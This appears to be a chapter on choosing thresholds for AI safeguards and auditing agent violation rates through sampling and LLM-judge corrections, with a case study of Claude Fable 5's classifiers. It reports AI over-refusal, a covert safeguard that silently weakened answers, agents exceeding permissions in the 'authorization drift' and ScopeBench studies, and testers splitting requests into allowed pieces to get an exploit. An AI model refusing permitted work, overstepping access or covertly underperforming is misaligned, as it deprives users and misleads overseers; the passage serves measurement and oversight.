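For example, a shop's refund agent might score each claim for fraud and hold suspicious ones for staff to check. Holding an honest claim costs €5 in staff time and goodwill, and paying a fraudulent one costs €40. Holding a claim therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of fraud is above 5/45, or about 11%. If the shop gets 10,000 claims a month, the scores might sort them into four groups: 9,000 claims with 0.5% fraud, 700 with 5%, 200 with 20% and 100 with 80%. The table shows the cost of holding different groups, assuming correct decisions cost nothing.

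| Groups held | Honest claims held | Fraudulent claims paid | Cost if fraud costs €40 | Cost if fraud costs €400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | €8,000 | €80,000 |
| 80% only | 20 | 120 | €4,900 | €48,100 |
| 80% and 20% | 180 | 80 | €4,100 | €32,900 |
| 80%, 20% and 5% | 845 | 45 | €6,025 | €22,225 |
| All | 9,800 | 0 | €49,000 | €49,000 |

When a fraudulent payment costs €40, the threshold is 11%, so holding the top two groups is cheapest. At €400 the threshold falls to 1.2%, so the shop should also hold the 5% group. Even in the €40 case, 180 of the 300 held claims are honest, which shows that a checker can have the right threshold and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags.

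The cheapest threshold can still break the shop's limits. Suppose the shop wants to let through fraud equal to at most 0.5% of claims and hold up at most 5% of honest claims. Holding two groups lets through fraud equal to 0.8% of claims. Holding three reduces that to 0.45% but holds up 8.6% of honest claims. No threshold in the table meets both limits, so the shop needs a better checker or must accept that one of its limits is unrealistic.

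### Whose costs count

The €5 figure applies only if staff eventually refund honest customers. If the agent refuses them outright and they give up, each one loses the €40 refund as well as the time, so a false alarm costs about €45. The threshold becomes 45/85, or 53%, and the agent should refuse only the group with 80% fraud. But the shop keeps the €40, so if it counts only its own costs, a false alarm is almost free or even profitable, and by the same formula it should refuse nearly everyone. A separate limit on over-refusal is useful because it protects people whose losses don't appear in the shop's accounts.

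Disputes about rare catastrophes are harder to settle. When a miss costs vastly more than a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is roughly C_f/C_m, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If two people's estimates of the cost of a miss differ by a factor of a thousand, their thresholds do too. Suppose wrongly blocking a question about a virus costs the user €10. Someone who estimates the damage from misuse at €10 million would block at a probability of one in a million, and someone who estimates it at €10 billion would block at one in a billion. Nobody has enough labelled cases to check that a classifier can tell those probabilities apart, so in practice people argue about whether to block the whole subject.

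### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic had to make this choice with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The model was good enough at hacking and biology to help serious attackers, so Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. A false alarm was therefore less harmful to the user than a refusal, because they still got an answer, though from the older model.

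At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions flagged by mistake. If 1% of sessions were harmful and the classifiers caught all of them, they would have interrupted up to about 4% of the rest. The figure does not measure how many harmful sessions the classifiers missed.

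People soon complained about the safeguards. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* described harmless requests that set them off. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine incident-response and forensic work. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

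Anthropic knowingly accepted false alarms in biology when it launched Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. It judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for the average user, but biologists benefited little from the early release.

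The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fable's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of the traffic, around 30% of their requests could have been affected.

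Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and have "very few false positives". Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

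Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean less total harm. A user who knows a request was blocked can rephrase it, use another model or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Such a user also won't report the problem, so a company that measures over-refusal by counting refusals or complaints will miss these cases. An over-refusal limit should count deliberately weakened answers to allowed requests as refusals.

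A reported miss soon pushed the threshold the other way. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the miss was minor because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the harm, the miss hurt the company mainly through the suspension.

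Users can also be charged for harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests that its biology, distillation (model-copying) and AI-development classifiers block before any reply. Anthropic does this to discourage coordinated attacks and says that false alarms are rarest in those categories.

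Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in August by rewriting the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't give a miss rate, so readers can't tell whether it now misses more of them. Professional virology and drug development remained blocked.

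Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic tested for both kinds of mistake. The new classifiers flagged every harmful example in one test set, and they blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. This fits the rule that limits should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, since a missed violation can do more harm when the model is more capable.

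Part of the change was in the policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards were designed to block. Blocking such a request can be correct under the old policy but an over-refusal under the new one. As with a changed grader, a fair comparison has to apply the same policy to both versions.

A better threshold would still have missed some harm. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete exploit from it alone. But in four sessions they split the work into pieces that the policy allowed and obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. The cost rule treats each request separately, so it misses harm that comes from combining them.

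### What an average can hide

The safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average, but some people ran into them far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that the weaker model took over on roughly 8% of its tasks. Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

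These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure because the test tasks differ from ordinary traffic. Suppose 95% of sessions are everyday work that triggers a classifier 0.5% of the time, and 5% are security or biology work that triggers one 80% of the time. The overall rate would be about 4.5%, which satisfies a 5% limit even though the model would be close to useless for security and biology work.

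Vals AI's scores show the same effect. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

The cost rule also overlooks how often each user meets a false alarm, because it weights every false alarm equally. An engineer interrupted once a month will be annoyed, but one interrupted every hour will stop using the agent. A company should therefore set an over-refusal limit for each important group of users or type of work, as well as an overall limit. For example, it might allow the agent to refuse 1% of all permitted requests, and no more than 5% in any one type of work. It will usually need to sample small groups separately, since a random sample of all traffic may contain few of their sessions.

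### Agents that overstep while helping

Agents can do harm while carrying out an acceptable request. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that go beyond their permissions because the extra access looks useful. They call this "authorization drift", though it happens within a single task and isn't a lasting change in an agent's behaviour. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and the agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

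The researchers built 648 tasks in simulated workplaces. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke a boundary, and none involved an attacker. They collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. A script checked each tool call against a list of forbidden calls, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

None of the 13 models combined high task success with a low rate of boundary-crossing. The most capable models crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but crossed a boundary in 57.1%, and it completed only 39.9% without crossing one. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a boundary in 2.9% of runs but completed only 26.9%. The much smaller Ministral 3 14B had the highest rate of completing runs without crossing a boundary, at 62.7%. It completed fewer tasks than Sonnet but crossed boundaries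 far less often.

Llama's low violation rate is the agent equivalent of blanket refusal, since a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Cao and colleagues found a similar effect when they made models plan first and then carry out the plan. One Qwen model's rate of boundary-crossing fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%. A company that tracked only violations would have seen the improvement but missed the drop in success.

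The tasks don't seem to force a trade-off between refusals and violations. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models succeeded without overstepping. Three models overstepped in more than half their runs, and when one of them overstepped on a task, it did so again in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs, on average. Rerunning a task to get a result without violations would therefore help less than it would if violations were independent across runs.

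The rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary work. The researchers designed the benchmark as a stress test and normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a forbidden shortcut. One of the two models in those trials was the Qwen model with the highest rate in the main results, so the selection may have raised its rate. Human reviewers checked 20 tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 14. The study did not include Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether those models follow the same pattern.

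For an agent like this, a company can set a maximum rate of boundary-crossing and a minimum share of tasks that the agent completes without crossing a boundary. The company should count those tasks directly, because multiplying the agent's success rate by its compliance rate can give the wrong figure if the two are related. It can also let the agent ask a person for more access, or have a classifier approve actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. But needless requests for approval take up people's time, so the company should count them too.

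## How many outputs must an audit check?

A company that has set limits on violations and refusals must also check whether its agent meets them. People can rarely read every session, but they can read a random sample. The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is and how sure the company wants to be, and much less on the total number of sessions.

Checking is often patchy at present. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (20,621 of 33,596).

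But the figure doesn't show that people check agents' code less than each other's. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the humans'. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. Developers may also read code without leaving a record. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' code, though, were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human code.

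tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes that teams replace this kind of ad hoc review with a method from manufacturing, although it reports no trial of the idea.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch based on the number of defects in a random sample. For an agent, the batch could be all the sessions that one version handled in a week. Reviewers read n sessions and accept the batch if they find at most c violations. If they find more, the company checks the rest of the batch and looks for the cause, because correcting only the sampled violations would leave most of the others in place.

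To choose n and c, the company first picks two defect rates. The first is the acceptable quality level, the manufacturing counterpart of a tolerance. The second, which JMP's *Acceptance Single Sampling Plan* (2025) calls the rejectable quality level, is a rate at which the company wants the batch to fail almost every time. The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable level, and the consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting one at the rejectable level.

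If the true violation rate is p and the batch is much larger than the sample, the chance of acceptance is the binomial probability of finding c violations or fewer:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from n. The table shows the results for n = 200 and c = 4. Plotted as a graph, they form the plan's operating characteristic curve.

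| True violation rate | Chance that the plan accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 62.9% |
| 3% | 28.1% |
| 4% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

The plan separates 1% from 5% well, but a batch at 2% passes more often than it fails, and one at 3% passes more than a quarter of the time. If the company would be unhappy with 3%, it needs a larger sample. With a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, telling 1% from 3% takes about 520 reviews, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,600.

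The number four comes from a search. Suppose the company wants both risks to be at most 5%. If it permits no violations, a batch with a 1% violation rate will pass at least 95% of the time only if the sample has five sessions or fewer, but a batch with a 5% rate will fail at least 95% of the time only if the sample has 59 or more. As the company permits more violations, the two ranges eventually overlap, first at c = 4, where any sample of 181 to 198 sessions meets both requirements. Rounding up to 200 raises the producer's risk to 5.2%.

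Passing once is weak evidence that an agent meets the acceptable level. If reviewers find four violations in 200 sessions, the batch passes, but the 95% upper bound on the agent's violation rate is about 4.5%. Repeated audits help, because an agent with a steady 2% rate has only about a 16% chance of passing four weekly audits in a row. But an agent with a 1% rate will fail almost three weekly audits a year on average, so the company should expect to investigate some batches that turn out to be fine.

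A rule such as "review 10% of everything" gives very uneven protection. Ten per cent of 50 pull requests is five. If five of the 50 are faulty, the sample will include none of them 58% of the time. Ten per cent of 50,000 sessions is 5,000, which is far more than the company needs to tell a 1% fault rate from a 5% one.

### Stopping early

Reviewers can often decide before they reach the 200th session. In sequential sampling, they check sessions one at a time and compare how well the results so far fit the rejectable rate, p_r, and the acceptable rate, p_a. After m sessions with d violations, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

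L = (p_r/p_a)ᵈ × ((1 − p_r)/(1 − p_a))ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

Reviewers accept the batch when L falls to β/(1 − α) and reject it when L reaches (1 − β)/α. With violation rates of 1% and 5%, each violation multiplies L by five and each clean session multiplies it by about 0.96. For the same risks as the 200-session plan, reviewers can accept after 87 clean sessions, or after 127 sessions if one contains a violation. They reject if they find three violations in the first 48 sessions. The average number of reviews is roughly 130 for a batch with a 1% violation rate and 70 for one with a 5% rate.

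The company has to fix these boundaries in advance. If reviewers using the ordinary plan stopped whenever the results looked good, they would accept bad batches more often than the table shows.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, compared these plans with confidence intervals for checking the labels in training data. They calculated that acceptance sampling could need up to 50% fewer samples. That saving applies to sequential sampling with a cap on the number of items. Without the cap, reviewers could have to check many items when a batch's rate lies between the two levels.

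They also simulated audits of two public datasets with known errors. Their strict rule was designed to accept batches with a 1% error rate and reject those with 3%, and their relaxed rule used 2% and 5%. The table gives the number of items checked, which for sequential sampling is an average. The sample size needed for a confidence interval is shown as a range because it depends on the error rate assumed beforehand.

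| Dataset and share of wrong items | Rule | Fixed sample | Capped sequential sample | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, 6.4% | Strict | 585 | 92 | 803–1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, 6.4% | Relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288–443 |
| IMDB, 2.0% | Strict | 682 | 462 | 992–1,993 |
| IMDB, 2.0% | Relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260–501 |

Sequential sampling saved the most on CoNLL 2003, which was clearly bad under either rule. A fixed sample saved less, and on IMDB under the relaxed rule it was larger than the smaller of the two confidence-interval samples. Acceptance sampling also gives a verdict without a precise estimate of the violation rate, which a company needs if it wants to publish that rate or compare two months.

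### When violations are rare

The 200-session plan cannot enforce the refund agent's tolerance of 0.1%, because an agent at 0.5%, five times the limit, would pass almost every time.

The simplest strict audit permits no violations at all. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

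Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An audit that finds no violations in 300 sessions therefore supports no stronger claim than a violation rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a violation. If reviewers find one violation, they need about 4,700 sessions to make the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300.

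An agent that meets its tolerance can often fail such an audit. Suppose the refund agent's true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, so that 25 of the month's 50,000 sessions contain a violation. A random sample of 3,000 sessions will include at least one of those 25 about four-fifths of the time, and the company then can't make its claim from that sample. To give this agent at least a 90% chance of passing, while keeping the risk of accepting a month at the limit to 5%, the company would have to review more than 18,000 sessions and allow up to 12 violations in the sample.

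Few companies will pay people to read a third of their traffic. The company's script already checks every refund call, so reviewers only need to look for unauthorised promises in the text. They can also read more of the sessions where violations are more likely, if they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

### Looking harder where the risk is

YouTube does this to estimate its violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review funded by Google, describes the method. A classifier scores each video for risk, and YouTube divides the views into five groups, or strata, four by score and one for videos without a score. It then draws a random sample from each stratum, and trained reviewers judge the videos.

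Barnett tested the method on an invented population of views with an overall violation rate of 0.2%. The last column below shows the average number of violations reviewers would find.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views reviewed | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
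| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Reviewers would find about 24 violations in 4,000 views, or 0.6%. This is three times the true rate because the sample contains too many risky videos. To correct this, the auditor multiplies each stratum's violation rate by its share of all views and adds the results. On average, this gives the true rate of 0.2%.

Each stratum's sample size is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the stratum's share of views and p its violation rate. This allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as possible for a given number of reviews. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of 4,000 views. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match that precision. More strata would hardly help, since nearly doubling their number to nine reduced the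 standard deviation only to 0.052.

More than half of the reviews still go to the lowest-risk stratum. Its violation rate is low, but it is so large that it contains a fifth of all violations. A team that reviews only the changes that look risky misses these violations and can't estimate how many there are.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year, which gives each item its own chance of selection. In its production settings, the weight of item j is C(s + ε), where C is the number of times people saw the item, s is its risk score and ε is a small constant. An item's chance of selection on each draw, q, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Without ε, an item with a risk score of zero could never be selected, and no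 later correction could bring it into the estimate.

The auditor can get an unbiased estimate of the rate by counting each sampled item 1/q times, where q is the item's probability of being sampled. Suppose the refund company labels 5,000 of its 50,000 sessions as risky. It reviews 1,000 of those, or one in five, and 900 of the others, or one in 50. Reviewers find 20 violations among the risky sessions and one among the rest. The raw rate is 21/1,900, or 1.1%. But each reviewed risky session represents five sessions and each of the other reviewed sessions represents 50, so the estimated total is 20 × 5 + 1 × 50 = 150 violations, or 0.3% of all sessions.

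The single violation among the ordinary sessions accounts for a third of that estimate. If reviewers had found two there, the estimate would have been 0.4%. A common measure of this instability is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 1,900 reviews have an effective sample size of about 1,100. The formula does not depend on which sessions contain violations, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in its sample.

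At Pinterest, weighting by risk score as well as by views found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Weighting too heavily by risk score, however, makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and using its square narrowed it by a further 15% or so, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. A poor risk score therefore reduces precision without biasing the estimate.

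### What YouTube and Meta report

*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that publish this kind of rate: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, excluding spam.

Meta reports prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content, separately for each type of violation. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram. Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views.

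Both companies sample views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). Most agent sessions have one user, so a company can usually count all sessions equally. But if an agent writes help pages, a wrong page with 10,000 readers should count for more than one that nobody opens.

These rates are close to the refund agent's 0.1%, and estimating them precisely takes many reviews. Barnett reports that YouTube's quarterly estimate in early 2021 was 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. That required reviewing about 4,000 views a day, or some 360,000 over the quarter, which is more than twice the number of sessions the refund agent has in a quarter.

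The published ranges also leave out an important source of error, which is how reviewers label the samples. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, Instagram's rate for nudity and sexual activity went from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers. The change in labelling moved the rate by more than the width of either published range. Something similar happened with violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

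Changes to the rules have the same effect. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its violative view rate. As with a changed grader, the remedy is for reviewers to relabel some of the old sample.

### Mixed batches and related sessions

An audit can mislead if the batch mixes outputs from different processes. Suppose the refund company updates its agent halfway through the week, and the violation rate jumps from 0.2% to 5%. The week's average is 2.6%, and a batch with that rate passes the 200-session plan about 40% of the time. If the company had started a new batch with the update, the second half of the week would have passed only 2.6% of the time. A change of model, prompt or tools should always start a new batch.

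Klie and colleagues also assume that errors are independent. This matters less than it seems for a claim about one finished batch, because if reviewers draw 200 sessions at random from the whole week, the plan works even if all the violations happened on one evening. But the result may then be a poor guide to next week, when the trick behind those violations could spread or disappear.

Sampling messages in groups can make an audit worse at both accepting good batches and rejecting bad ones. Suppose reviewers read 20 sessions of ten messages each and count this as 200 messages. In the worst case, either every message in a session breaks the rule or none does, so the sample contains only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and a single bad session produces ten violations and fails the batch. A batch with 5% violations then passes if all 20 sessions are clean, which happens 36% of the time, compared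 with 2.6% for 200 messages drawn independently. A batch with 1% violations passes only 82% of the time instead of 95%.

Klie and colleagues handle this by checking whole sentences rather than single words. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) applies the same approach to software projects. Pull requests in one project share its habits and its agents, so the study samples 3,000 of 16,317 projects, stratified by how many pull requests they receive and how many of those come from agents. The company should therefore sample whole sessions of the refund agent. If a single business customer generates thousands of sessions, the company may need to sample customers first.

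### When reviewers disagree

The plan's calculations assume that reviewers recognise every violation and never flag an acceptable session. If 1% of the sessions in a batch contain violations and reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of the acceptable ones, they will flag about 2% of the sample, and the batch's chance of acceptance drops from 95% to 63%. If reviewers instead miss half of the violations in a batch with a 5% violation rate, its chance of acceptance rises from 2.6% to 44%.

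Even experts often disagree when a policy calls for judgement. In OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations, clinicians who graded the same model replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Annotators also make mistakes on simpler tasks, such as marking the names in a text. A later analysis of CoNLL 2003, a dataset built this way, found at least one mistake in 6.4% of sentences. Klie and colleagues warn that datasets can contain many errors even when annotators agree, because people can share a misunderstanding.

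Meta's figures give a rough idea of how often a second look changes a decision. Meta samples posts it has already acted on and has people label them again. In the first half of 2026, the new labels agreed with about 91% of actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Software made some of the original decisions, so the remaining 8% or 9% isn't purely disagreement between people. The sample also contains only posts already judged to be violations, which probably include more borderline cases than a random sample would.

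When violations are rare, wrong flags do the most damage, as with the automated tool-call checker. The company can correct for them, but it's better to remove the avoidable ones first. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which two people label an item and a third decides if they disagree. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of acceptable sessions, and their mistakes are independent, this procedure wrongly flags 0.7%.

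That calculation fails when the policy is ambiguous. If the refund policy doesn't define what counts as a promise, three reviewers may all read "you should get your money back" as one, and a fourth would probably agree with them. The meaning of hate speech depends on language and region, so Facebook also sends its samples to reviewers who know the relevant ones, according to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). For the refund agent, the simpler remedy is to collect the sessions on which reviewers disagree and rewrite the rule until they agree.

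## How accurate are rates measured by a language model judge?

A language model judge can grade every session, so a company doesn't have to rely on a small sample. But as with the automated tool-call checker, most of the judge's flags can be wrong when violations are rare.

Suppose the refund agent breaks its rule in 0.1% of sessions, and the judge flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of acceptable sessions (its specificity). In a month of 50,000 sessions, the judge flags 45 of the 50 violations and about 500 acceptable sessions. The measured violation rate is therefore 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. The measured rate would be 1% even if the agent never broke the rule.

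### Correcting the reported rate

If the company knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let θ be the true violation rate, p the share of sessions flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the violations and a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable sessions, so

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + 1 − Sp, and therefore

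θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. In the example, it gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate.

The correction is accurate only if the company's estimate of the specificity is accurate. If the company estimates 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%, well over the tolerance. If it estimates 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only to 0.11%.

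The company has to estimate both figures from gold labels, the trusted human judgements against which it checks the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the error in those estimates. It rests on this approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

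Here n is the number of sessions the judge grades, m₀ is the number of gold labels on acceptable sessions, and m₁ is the number on violations. Grading more sessions shrinks only the first term, but for the refund agent the middle term dominates. With 1,000 gold labels on acceptable sessions, the corrected rate is uncertain by about ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the tolerance.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 graded items and 200 gold labels. An ordinary 95% interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, but theirs contained it about 95% of the time. Their interval also did well on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

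### ScopeBench

The correction is more useful when violations are common, as they are in *ScopeBench*. The benchmark has 30 security-testing tasks, each with a hidden code that an agent can reach only by crossing a stated boundary. *ScopeBench* reports 1,440 runs with the boundary in place, 180 for each of eight models.

A script first checked whether the agent had submitted the code, which proves a violation, and found 227 such runs. But an agent can cross the boundary without finding the code, or find it and not submit it. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 therefore searched the other 1,213 runs for violations and flagged 331. Together the two checks put the violation rate at 38.8%. No task had a permitted solution, so this rate is probably much higher than in ordinary work.

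The creators then compared the judge's verdicts with five experts' labels on 100 runs. The judge flagged all 74 runs that most of the experts considered violations, but it passed only 17 of the other 26, a specificity of 65.4%. One or two experts had also considered eight of the nine wrongly flagged runs violations, so many of these were close calls.

In a second check, one expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the main experiment without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found no missed violations but disagreed with 14 of the 50 flags. The creators estimated the judge's specificity at 90.5%, after adjusting for it having flagged only 27% of the runs it searched.

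Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's share of the results, but not the script's, lowered the violation rate for all models together from 38.8% to about 32%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 30.0% to 22.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 65.6% to 61.9%. The order of the eight models stayed the same.

The result for the weakest offender, Trinity Large Thinking, is less convincing. The correction lowered its rate from 13.3% to 4.4%, the rate found by the script alone. The judge flagged 9.3% of Trinity's remaining runs, slightly less than its estimated false-alarm rate of 9.5%, so the correction treated all 16 flags as mistakes. This assumes that the judge has the same false-alarm rate for every model, and an audit of 100 runs is too small to check this across eight models.

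The choice of gold labels mattered even more. With the 65.4% specificity from the first check, the correction would have erased every judge-only violation for six of the eight models. The second check was the right choice because it came from the same runs being measured.

### Rivals to the correction

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the sessions that the judge graded. The company calculates how much the judge's rate exceeds the human rate in that sample, then subtracts this excess from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 112 of 10,000 sampled sessions, and people find 11 violations. The excess is 1.01 percentage points, so an overall judge rate of 1.09% becomes 0.08%. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

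Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen ones. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using fewer than 50 human labels for each pair of models. The tuned prediction-powered method gave 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they barely narrow down a share that must lie between 0 and 1.

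But the true rates ranged from 10% to 90% in their simulations and were close to 50% in their real examples. The variance formulas allow a rough comparison of the methods at a true rate of 0.1%. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to estimate that rate to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The figures are for randomly chosen human labels, unlimited judge labels and a judge sensitivity of 90%.

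| Method | Judge with 99% specificity | Judge with 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 15,400 | 15,400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 194,000 | 3,600 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 154,000 | 3,100 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 14,200 | 2,900 |

A judge with 99% specificity barely helps to estimate this rate. The tuned method gives the judge's labels a weight of only about 0.08 and saves 7% of the human work, while the other two methods make the estimate far worse than ignoring the judge. Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only when the specificity is above about 99.93%. The required specificity is lower when violations are common, but judges can still fall short of it. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena gave a better estimate than the same number of human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

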